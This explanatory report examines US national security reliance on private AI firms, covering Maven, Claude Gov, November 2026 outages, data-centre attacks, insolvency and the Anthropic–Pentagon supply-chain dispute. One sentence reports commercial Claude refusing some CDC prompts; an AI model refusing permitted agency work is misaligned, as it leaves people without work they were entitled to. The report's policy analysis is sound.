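# National security reliance on private AI companies: who is responsible for continuity, security standards and incident response

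## What private AI infrastructure is and how national security came to rely on it

Private AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and software that companies own and other organisations pay to use to run artificial intelligence. Its customers include armed forces, intelligence agencies and essential services. In early 2026 the US military fought a war with Iran using one company's targeting software, which included a second company's AI model and ran on a third company's cloud.

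In *Non-State Entities and National Security*, Kris (2026), a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, describes a shift from products to services and from selling to leasing. An army that has bought a tank keeps it even if the maker goes bankrupt, but an army that subscribes to a service needs the company to keep providing it. Kris adds that the big technology companies, unlike traditional arms makers, earn much of their money from civilian and foreign customers, so they can afford to turn a government down.

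### The layers of the AI stack

Running an AI model takes several layers of equipment and software, together known as the AI stack. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides them into hardware manufacturing, computing facilities, models and delivery systems. Different companies may control a cloud service and the building it runs in, so it helps to consider the two separately.

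Chips are the bottom layer of AI infrastructure. NVIDIA sells them to most of the industry, while Google and Amazon also design their own. A chip company can withhold future shipments, but chips already installed keep working.

The chips sit in data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. The operator, a failure at the power company or an enemy attack can shut a data centre down. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

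Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out the computing power in those buildings. If a cloud company suspends an account, or loses a group of data centres to a fault, everything that runs there stops.

The next part is the model, which is essentially a very large file of learned numbers called weights. Whether the developer can switch the model off depends on where that file is stored. The best-known models in US government use are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

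Delivery software, the top layer, connects the model to users and their data. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies much of the US military's delivery software. If this software fails, users lose access to the model even though the model is still running.

AI models, chips and cloud services can't be combined freely. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) lists the pairings as of February 2026: Anthropic trained on Amazon's chips and relied mainly on Amazon's cloud, Google used its own chips and cloud, xAI worked with Oracle and trained mostly on NVIDIA chips, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. Long contracts bind these companies to each other, and moving a model to a different environment can undo months of work. A customer who wants to change models may also have to work with a different cloud.

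### One request from an analyst and back

Answering a single question with the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, depends on many parties. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and documents on a single map, and lets a user pick a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. Suppose an analyst in 2025 wants to know which of forty field reports mention the same air-defence unit.

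The analyst opens Maven on a classified network and uploads the reports to a tool named Maven Threads. Stanley called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" during a demonstration that DefenseScoop (2026) reported. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places Maven Threads in Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which links Maven to language models (AI models that read and write text). The platform passes the question and the documents to Claude.

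According to Anthropic and Palantir's November 2024 announcement of their partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Claude runs through Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for operating models, inside a Palantir environment hosted on AWS. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, had accredited that environment at Impact Level 6, which covers data classified up to Secret. Amazon's servers compute Claude's answers, which reach the analyst through Palantir's software.

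Answering the question therefore depends on the products of three companies and on whoever supplies the electricity. Several agencies are also involved. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads, took over oversight of Maven in 2026, and according to GovConWire, the Army handles new contracts with Palantir. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work.

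Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Where the model runs, and who controls it there

Government users can reach a model in three ways, and the developer's power over it is different in each.

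| Where the model runs | Can the developer stop or change it? | Who else can stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| On servers the provider controls | Yes, at any time | The cloud company and the power supplier |
| As a copy in a government cloud | No, but it can decline to supply the next version | The cloud company, the delivery software company and the government |
| On government computers, from weights the government holds | No | The government, and its power supplier |

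"Government cloud" is a slightly misleading name. It usually means a walled-off part of a commercial cloud, which the company still owns and runs.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest public account of the difference between the first two arrangements. The order comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Commercial Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

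Anthropic hands over Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor inside Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use, which existed only in writing, with no technical means of enforcement.

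The Pentagon had argued the opposite in a March 2026 memo, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied in an April filing, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it had no "kill switch". At that point, each side had only asserted its position. By August the government had presented no evidence against Anthropic's claim, and the court treated the company's lack of access as undisputed.

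That settles the question of a remote shutdown for Claude Gov, but the customer still depends on the developer. A deployed model never changes and can't be patched like ordinary software, so every improvement requires a complete replacement that only the developer can supply. The customer's copy also keeps whatever the developer trained into it, including a tendency to refuse certain requests.

If the government held the weights on its own machines, it would no longer depend on the cloud company either. With open-weight models, it could do this without the developer's continued consent. Getting enough computers is harder. Stanley's testimony sets out a plan for national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts on federal land, next to power plants on military bases, with regional centres of 10 megawatts or more and portable units of up to one megawatt that can work with no outside connection.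 In May 2026 most of this had not yet been built, and the Pentagon was using industry's existing capacity in the meantime.

### How the US military adopted commercial models

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to sift drone video with AI, because the military had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Language models arrived later, and Claude reached classified networks in November 2024 through the Palantir and Amazon arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on those networks (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*), and CSIS agrees.

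For more than a year it was also the only one. A defence official told Defense One this was because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon supplied the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. By that account, the Pentagon came to rely on one developer more because of the cloud it already rented than because of any decision to have a single supplier. Michael has since called this reliance a mistake, regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because any sole supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

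The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025, and on 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four contracts had a ceiling of $200 million. The combined $800 million is a maximum, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out, and the Pentagon would spend it only if it exercised every option. The US military was a prestigious customer for these companies but not a large one; OpenAI alone had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025. The Pentagon already had access to Claude before the July contract, having used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March.

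Maven grew much faster than the model contracts. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the budget. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the fiscal 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to it. Stanley put the number of users at over 50,000 in May 2026. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so Stanley's figure is safer. Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

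It is harder to say how much of this depends on the language model. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling more than 13,000 strikes within weeks. But much of Maven's work is computer vision, which uses different models to find vehicles and buildings in images. The only public estimate that separates the two is that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. This is thin evidence for such large effects, since it comes from one anonymous official in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

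In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offered Gemini first and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Almost 1.7 million people had used the portal by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. That figure includes everyone who has tried it, so it is a poor measure of how many people rely on it. The Pentagon also says the portal has hundreds of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), but one official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents there at all, and that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

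On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon widened its choice of AI suppliers for classified work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) covers SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the morning's announcement named seven companies and that Oracle joined later the same day. The department did not say how much the agreements are worth. They don't provide eight interchangeable models, because some of the companies are there mainly for their models and others for chips or cloud services.

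Civilian agencies and essential services have also come to rely on private AI, with less publicity. ARI's examples include drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration, analysis of border crossings, fraud detection at banks and maintenance of the electricity grid. ARI also cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week.

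### Four meanings of "responsible"

When people ask who was responsible for the failure of one of these systems, they can mean at least four things: who runs and repairs the system, who sets the standard it has to meet, who pays for the failure, or who answers to the public. An accrediting agency, a contracting office or the president could set the standard. The president directs agencies through memoranda such as NSPM-11 of June 2026, on AI in the national security enterprise.

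Companies mostly fall outside the last group. Kris's main worry is that they now hold national security capabilities while their directors answer to no voters. Officials do have to answer, at least when they are questioned. In a July 2026 letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) asked what Congress and the public are told about the military's use of the eight companies' tools.

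An ordinary power cut can divide the four roles among four parties. Suppose a storm cuts the electricity to an Amazon data centre that runs the analyst's model, and the backup generators fail to start. Amazon's engineers restore service. DISA set the standard that the environment had to meet before classified data could go there. Who pays depends on the contracts, but suppose Palantir had promised the Army a minimum level of service and now owes it a refund. The defence secretary answers to the public, because Congress will want to know why a command lost its targeting software during an operation. The model's developer has none of the four roles here, though news coverage might well focus on it. The refund would cover only part of a subscription and would not compensate the command for the delayed operation.

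## When a company's outage becomes a national security matter

Technology companies have outages all the time, and for most of their customers a partial refund closes the matter. An outage becomes a national security matter when three conditions hold at once:

- The function that stops matters to security. Targeting and air traffic control do, and a music service doesn't.
- Users can't move to another provider or method soon enough. In terms of time, the function's replacement time is longer than its tolerable outage.
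- The harm reaches people who are not the company's customers.

The condition about time is easy to overlook. The US statutory definition of critical infrastructure, which ARI quotes, covers systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, but it does not distinguish between losing a system for ten minutes and for ten days.

### Two functions, with numbers

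Suppose a military headquarters uses two AI models from the same company. Staff officers use a language model to draft reports, and a watch team uses the other model to help sort satellite heat readings into missile launches and false alarms. The company's service fails for a day. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Drafting reports | Missile warning support |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable outage | 3 days | 2 minutes |
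| Replacement time | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Time without the function | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Time beyond the tolerable outage | None | 28 minutes |
| Who bears the harm | The drafters | Anyone the missile could hit |

A function stays down until the provider repairs it or the customer switches to an alternative. The drafters switch after four hours, so they lose half a working day. A missile can cross the Gulf in less than ten minutes, and the watch team needs to switch within two, but it takes 30.

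The same outage would do no harm if the watch team had a second system already running that took over within 30 seconds.

The reverse can happen to the drafters. Suppose the reports are intelligence assessments, the provider never comes back, and clearing a new model for classified work takes three months. The headquarters can return to writing by hand only if it has kept enough people who can do it. If it hasn't, a function with a tolerable outage of three days will be unavailable for three months. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to step in. If they are right, replacement times will grow even where the technology becomes more reliable.

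### The outages of November 2026

Five large organisations lost important systems within six days in November 2026. These failures are the best recent evidence of what happens when a shared system stops, although none of them began in an AI model.

| Date | Organisation | Cause given | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Hidden software defect, exposed by heavy load | Email, Teams and the Copilot assistant, for about a day |
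| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Installation of a router | Departures nationwide, for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Some payments, with delays |
| 17 November | Apple | Faulty internal update | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare, temporarily |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, which a senior official linked to security patches | A classified internal network, for an undisclosed time |

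The air traffic failure is the only one that clearly meets all three conditions. It is also the closest in structure to the military's use of AI, because a private company runs the FAA's communications network. The defence contractor L3Harris (2025) describes the network as a managed service that it designed, operates and maintains for more than 4,400 FAA sites. The company advertised reliability of 99.99971 percent, which allows about a minute and a half of downtime a year.

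L3Harris was moving this network from copper wire to fibre. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the sequence of events, as reported in Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026). Technicians tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. They had trouble again when they returned on 13 November, because the main fibre line had a fault they didn't know about. A technician forced the installation through, which flooded the backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the country.

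The FAA counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern, systems became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy stopped departures nationwide. The network settled once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

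Controllers can't work for long with an unstable radar picture, and the FAA had no alternative it could switch to in time, so it kept aircraft on the ground, which was safe but expensive. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, stranding passengers who had no contract with L3Harris, though the FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of the cancellations.

The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris says two types of router were incompatible, while Juniper, the router's maker, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Duffy faulted L3Harris for taking too long to find the problem, and later told Congress that the department needs to watch its contractors more closely (Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026)). Bedford took full responsibility and so is the one who faces Congress,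 but that doesn't settle who compensates the airlines.

Microsoft's outage was longer and affected far more people, but it is a weaker case. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect was in the servers that connect users to their mail. Three ordinary things coincided that day: Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams onto these servers, some of them were down for planned maintenance, and North American use was at its peak. Servers stopped responding under the load, and the system moved their traffic to the remaining ones.

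At the worst point, more than 80 percent of these servers were unresponsive, and users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems within about an hour (Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). The faulty change had been running worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's engineers did the repairs and had still not declared the outage over more than 30 hours after they began investigating (Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*).

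The heads of Australia's domestic spy agency and federal police confirmed that the Microsoft outage had affected their organisations, and the Australian government invoked an agreement with Microsoft to get priority in the restoration (Reuters (2026), in *Australia’s spy agency, federal police hit by Microsoft outage*). Such an agreement is useful, but less so if Microsoft has promised many governments the same priority. The Pentagon had signed a $9.7 billion deal in May covering Microsoft software, and on the second day of the outage it was still unclear whether its operations had been affected (Cook (2026), in *Microsoft outage comes after Pentagon signed $9.7b software deal*).

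The outage affected agencies that matter to security and people well beyond Microsoft's own customers. Whether it met the condition about time depends on what those agencies were using Microsoft for. A spy agency can go a day without office email, but it may not be able to do without intrusion alerts for that long. Microsoft's list of affected services includes Defender, its security software.

The harm from JPMorgan Chase's bug spread beyond its own customers, delaying transfers for people at other banks too. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Wells Fargo customers couldn't get to their money either. But most payments can wait a few hours, and the bank fixed the problem before the delays did lasting damage to the financial system. Apple's outage doesn't meet the criterion of importance to security.

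The NSA case is harder to judge because the agency disclosed so little. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) identified the system as NSANet, which employees use for classified work. The NSA said that mission-critical capabilities "remain fully operational" and credited several layers of backup. If that is right, the outage stayed within what the agency could tolerate, but there is no outside account to check the claim against.

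### Were the outages connected?

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said on 17 November that the government had "zero evidence" of hostile action in any of these events, and that they had separate causes. Microsoft had explained its outage in detail the day before, and Bedford explained the FAA's to Congress two weeks later. Both accounts fit what Rubio said. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system that handles open-source intelligence, but nobody has linked that breach to the outages.

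AI may also contribute to outages less directly. AI tools now find software flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and rushed fixes break things. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this had happened at the NSA. An alert in October had warned of serious flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Clayton told Fox News some systems did "not come back up" after the patching. His account is plausible and he is in a position to know, but it comes from a television interview on the day of the outage, not from a technical investigation.

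Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, applied the same explanation to all the outages, but it fits the others badly. Microsoft began rolling out its faulty change in July, months before the PHP alert, and said AI had not caused the outage. The FAA's contractor was replacing old wiring.

Mark Giles, research chief at the company that owns the outage tracker Downdetector, thinks the timing was mostly coincidence. Downdetector logged 6.4 million US complaints that week, four times the usual number. It also counted four large outages, compared with an average of slightly more than one a week, but two other weeks in the past year had more. The data show that a cluster like this is within the normal range, but they can't rule out that patching contributed, because they record complaints and not causes. Coincidence is the better explanation for the cluster,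 though patching probably explains the NSA case.

If Clayton is correct, a company's AI can contribute to an outage at an intelligence agency without any of that company's services failing.

### Many users, one supplier

A common-cause failure happens when many systems fail at once because of a fault they share. Microsoft had plenty of spare servers, but they had the same defect as the main ones, so they failed too. After the ground stop, the FAA reconfigured more than 60 other Juniper routers to switch off the function that had started the flood.

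Organisations that seem unconnected to their users can fail together when they rent from the same cloud company. On 20 October 2025 AWS had a major outage in its Northern Virginia region. Amazon later explained that two automated processes had interfered with each other and left a blank entry where the address of an important database service should have been, so software across the region could no longer find the database. Amazon's engineers restored the address by hand within about three hours, but other Amazon services depended on that database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The messaging app Signal, several British banks and Britain's tax authority all had trouble that day.

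Each of those losses was tolerable on its own. Failures that happen together do more harm than the same failures happening separately, because the usual alternatives also fail or run out of capacity. A customer whose bank's app fails can pay with a card from another bank, but has fewer such options if ten banks' apps fail together. Similarly, if ten agencies all try to move to a second AI provider on the same morning, it may not have the computing power to take them. In the test's terms, a common-cause failure lengthens replacement times just when people need replacements.

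AI adds a shared layer above the cloud. ARI points out that other sectors depend on models built by a handful of companies, so a vulnerability in one model can carry over into the software built on it. The failure may not look like an outage, because a model that gives bad answers after an attack would keep running, and its users might not know to switch.

Having several models protects against outages less than it seems to. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok instead of Claude, but they still reach the models through Palantir's software, so a fault there could cut off access to all of them. Two models that run on the same cloud are also both exposed to its failures. It makes sense to count suppliers separately at each layer of the AI stack and use the lowest number.

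Pendleton and colleagues also warn that AI and the power grid depend on each other. Grid operators increasingly use AI to manage electricity, and AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. If a grid operator relies on a model to balance supply during a heatwave, and the model runs in a data centre on the same grid, a power failure could take away the tool that the operator would use to end it. Pendleton and colleagues contrast this with banking, where a failed model might mean an unneeded fraud alert. They expect the risk to the grid to grow, but the outages of November 2026 aren't examples of it.

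### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain (WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026)).

Cloud companies normally spread a region over several sites so that a fire or flood at one doesn't stop the rest. This works well against accidents, which rarely strike two sites on the same day, but an enemy can choose to hit several at once. Repairs are also slow, since a destroyed data hall needs new power equipment, cooling and chips. A customer with a working copy of its systems in another country might be back within hours, while one whose data had to stay in the region could wait for months.

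Neither international law nor American law clearly obliges any government to defend a particular company's building against another state's weapons. The UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack but does not require it to protect each building. A state controls its own airspace, so defending data centres in the UAE and Bahrain falls first to those countries' armed forces. The United States may help, as a matter of policy or under its agreements with them.

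The position is only a little clearer on American soil. The Constitution requires the federal government to protect the states against invasion, and the armed forces would respond to an attack. But the government owes that duty to the states, which gives a company no obvious way to demand air defence for one site. A company whose building was hit abroad could not sue the US government for negligence to recover its losses, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Act also excludes claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime.

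The owner of a data centre can do little to defend it from attack. It can harden the building, post guards and install sensors. But in the United States, shooting down a drone is generally a federal crime, because the law treats drones as aircraft, and federal law also bans private use of radio jammers. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises data centre developers, tells them to weigh regional stability before they build abroad. For most companies, the choice of site is probably the strongest protection available.

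A company might get compensation from the host government. In their investment treaty, the United States and Bahrain promise each other's investors "full protection and security", which arbitrators usually interpret as a duty of reasonable care. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a foreign shareholder in a shrimp farm destroyed during a military operation, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. An air force that tried to stop the drones and missed would probably have met that standard. Commercial property insurance usually excludes war, and cloud contracts usually excuse the provider for events outside its control, so the company and its customers are likely to bear much of the loss.

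Military customers can also change a data centre's legal status. A commercial data centre is normally a civilian object, which an enemy may not attack. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, it becomes a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a similar definition. A data centre that hosts targeting software could well qualify. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, but a hospital renting servers in the same building is exposed to a danger it did not choose and may not know about.

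This is an argument for the Pentagon's plan to put computing centres on military bases, where the armed forces already guard the perimeter. The plan would move the most dangerous workloads away from civilian ones, but it would not protect the commercial data centres the Pentagon is using in the meantime.

### When a provider runs out of money

Insolvency gives more warning than an outage, but the service may never come back. In September 2013 the cloud storage company Nirvanix gave customers about two weeks to move their data before it closed, and it filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards. Two weeks would be far too short for the Pentagon, which would have needed months to replace Claude, according to Defense One.

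The risk differs by layer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have large profits from other businesses, while a model developer that spends more than it earns depends on investors continuing to fund it. Pendleton and colleagues note that the AI boom depends on hundreds of billions of dollars of expected private investment, concentrated in a few companies. Some of the money is borrowed: Oracle, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks, raised $18 billion in a single bond sale in September 2025. If a company with that much debt failed, its lenders would have a say in what happened next, although borrowing on that scale doesn't indicate that failure is near.

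American bankruptcy law offers a company two main routes. In a reorganisation, it keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts, and customers may notice very little. In a liquidation, a trustee sells what the company owns, and the service usually ends. In either case, the company or trustee can reject a contract that neither side has finished performing. The customer can then claim damages, but lenders whose loans are secured by specific assets, such as the chips or the building, get paid from those assets first.

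Federal law gives the government one advantage over ordinary customers by restricting the transfer of its contracts without its consent. In the *West Electronics* case (1988), a federal appeals court held that a bankrupt maker of power supplies for missile launchers could not keep its Air Force contract against the government's wishes. This makes it easier for the government to leave a failing supplier, but it helps little if the supplier withdraws.

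If an AI developer goes bankrupt, whether an agency can keep using its model depends mainly on who holds the weights. Bankruptcy law lets a customer that licenses software or trade secrets keep using what it already has as long as it keeps paying, but the customer can't demand updates or maintenance. Model weights would probably count as a trade secret. An agency with a licensed copy of Claude Gov in a government cloud could therefore keep using it for a while, provided that the cloud company stayed in business, though the model would slowly go out of date. An agency that used a model on the developer's own servers would have bought a service and would hold no copy, so it would lose access on the day the servers stopped.

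A valuable developer would most likely be sold. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States would review a purchase by a foreign buyer for security risks. An American buyer would generally not face this review, and it could set its own terms for military customers once the existing contracts ran out.

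## When a company restricts what the government may do with its model

A government can lose the use of a product even when nothing has broken and nobody has gone bankrupt, because the company may choose to hold something back. It can do that in four ways:

- It can refuse to sell, as Google did when it left Project Maven in 2018.
- It can sell the model with a use restriction, a clause that forbids certain uses.
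- It can train the model to decline certain tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into this with commercial Claude in 2025.
- It can withdraw a service that the customer already relies on. Microsoft did this to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after press reports that the unit kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. President Trump criticised the company for it, as Kris notes.

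Withdrawal is the worst of these for continuity, because the customer may only start looking for a replacement after losing the service. A use restriction led the Pentagon to declare an American company a supply chain risk, even though such restrictions look much milder because the customer can read them before signing.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-known earlier case involves Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukraine's army has depended on since 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, and they lost their connection before they arrived. The Ukrainians thought Starlink coverage was on near the coast, but it never had been. They asked Musk to turn it on for the attack, and he refused. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage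 off, but Isaacson soon corrected this.

So in Crimea Musk declined to extend a service rather than cutting one off. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that in a separate incident Musk ordered coverage shut down in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. That would be a withdrawal of existing service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Reuters's sources are anonymous, so this incident is less certain than the refusal over Crimea, which Musk has confirmed.

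### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

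Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection would no longer apply if the models became good enough. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would grow stronger as models improved. For example, an agency might lawfully buy one person's location records, but a model could use the same kind of data to piece together the movements of millions of people.

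On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft clauses throughout this period, and the court found their emails respectful. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

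At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and that agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

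Michael set out the case afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March, arguing that the risk had grown from manageable to unacceptable during the negotiations. His reasons were that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, had claimed a role in approving operations and had turned hostile in the press, and that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

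### What section 4713 requires

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The more important one turned out to be section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used. It lets the head of an agency shut a supplier out of the agency's information technology, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains most of the steps:

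1. The agency identifies a supply chain risk. The statute defines this as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, at any stage from design to retirement. The purpose or effect must be to spy on, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's use, or the information on it.
2. The agency notifies the supplier and gives it a chance to respond. If the agency head decides that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, notice can wait, but the agency must give it as soon as practicable once it has dealt with the emergency.
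3. The agency head finds, in writing, that exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The finding must also specify what kinds of action the agency may take.
4. The agency acts. It can refuse to contract with the supplier, and it can stop its contractors from using the supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work.
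5. The supplier has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the decision. No other court may do so.

Hegseth took the urgent route, so Anthropic had no chance to respond before the exclusion took effect. Anthropic says in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March (Anthropic (2026)). The Pentagon later considered the company's objections and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, so Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

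Three of the definition's four verbs describe things that a spy or saboteur would do. The fourth, "manipulate", can mean something sinister or just handling a thing with skill, and most of the litigation was about which meaning Congress intended.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March and asked the court to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend it on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military obtains AI during a war. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's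 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao.

The judges start from the ordinary meanings of the statute's words. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes malice or secrecy, so on this reading a supplier can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. The fullest public analysis of this part of the opinion is CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so its criticism of the ruling is expected, but it quotes both opinions closely.

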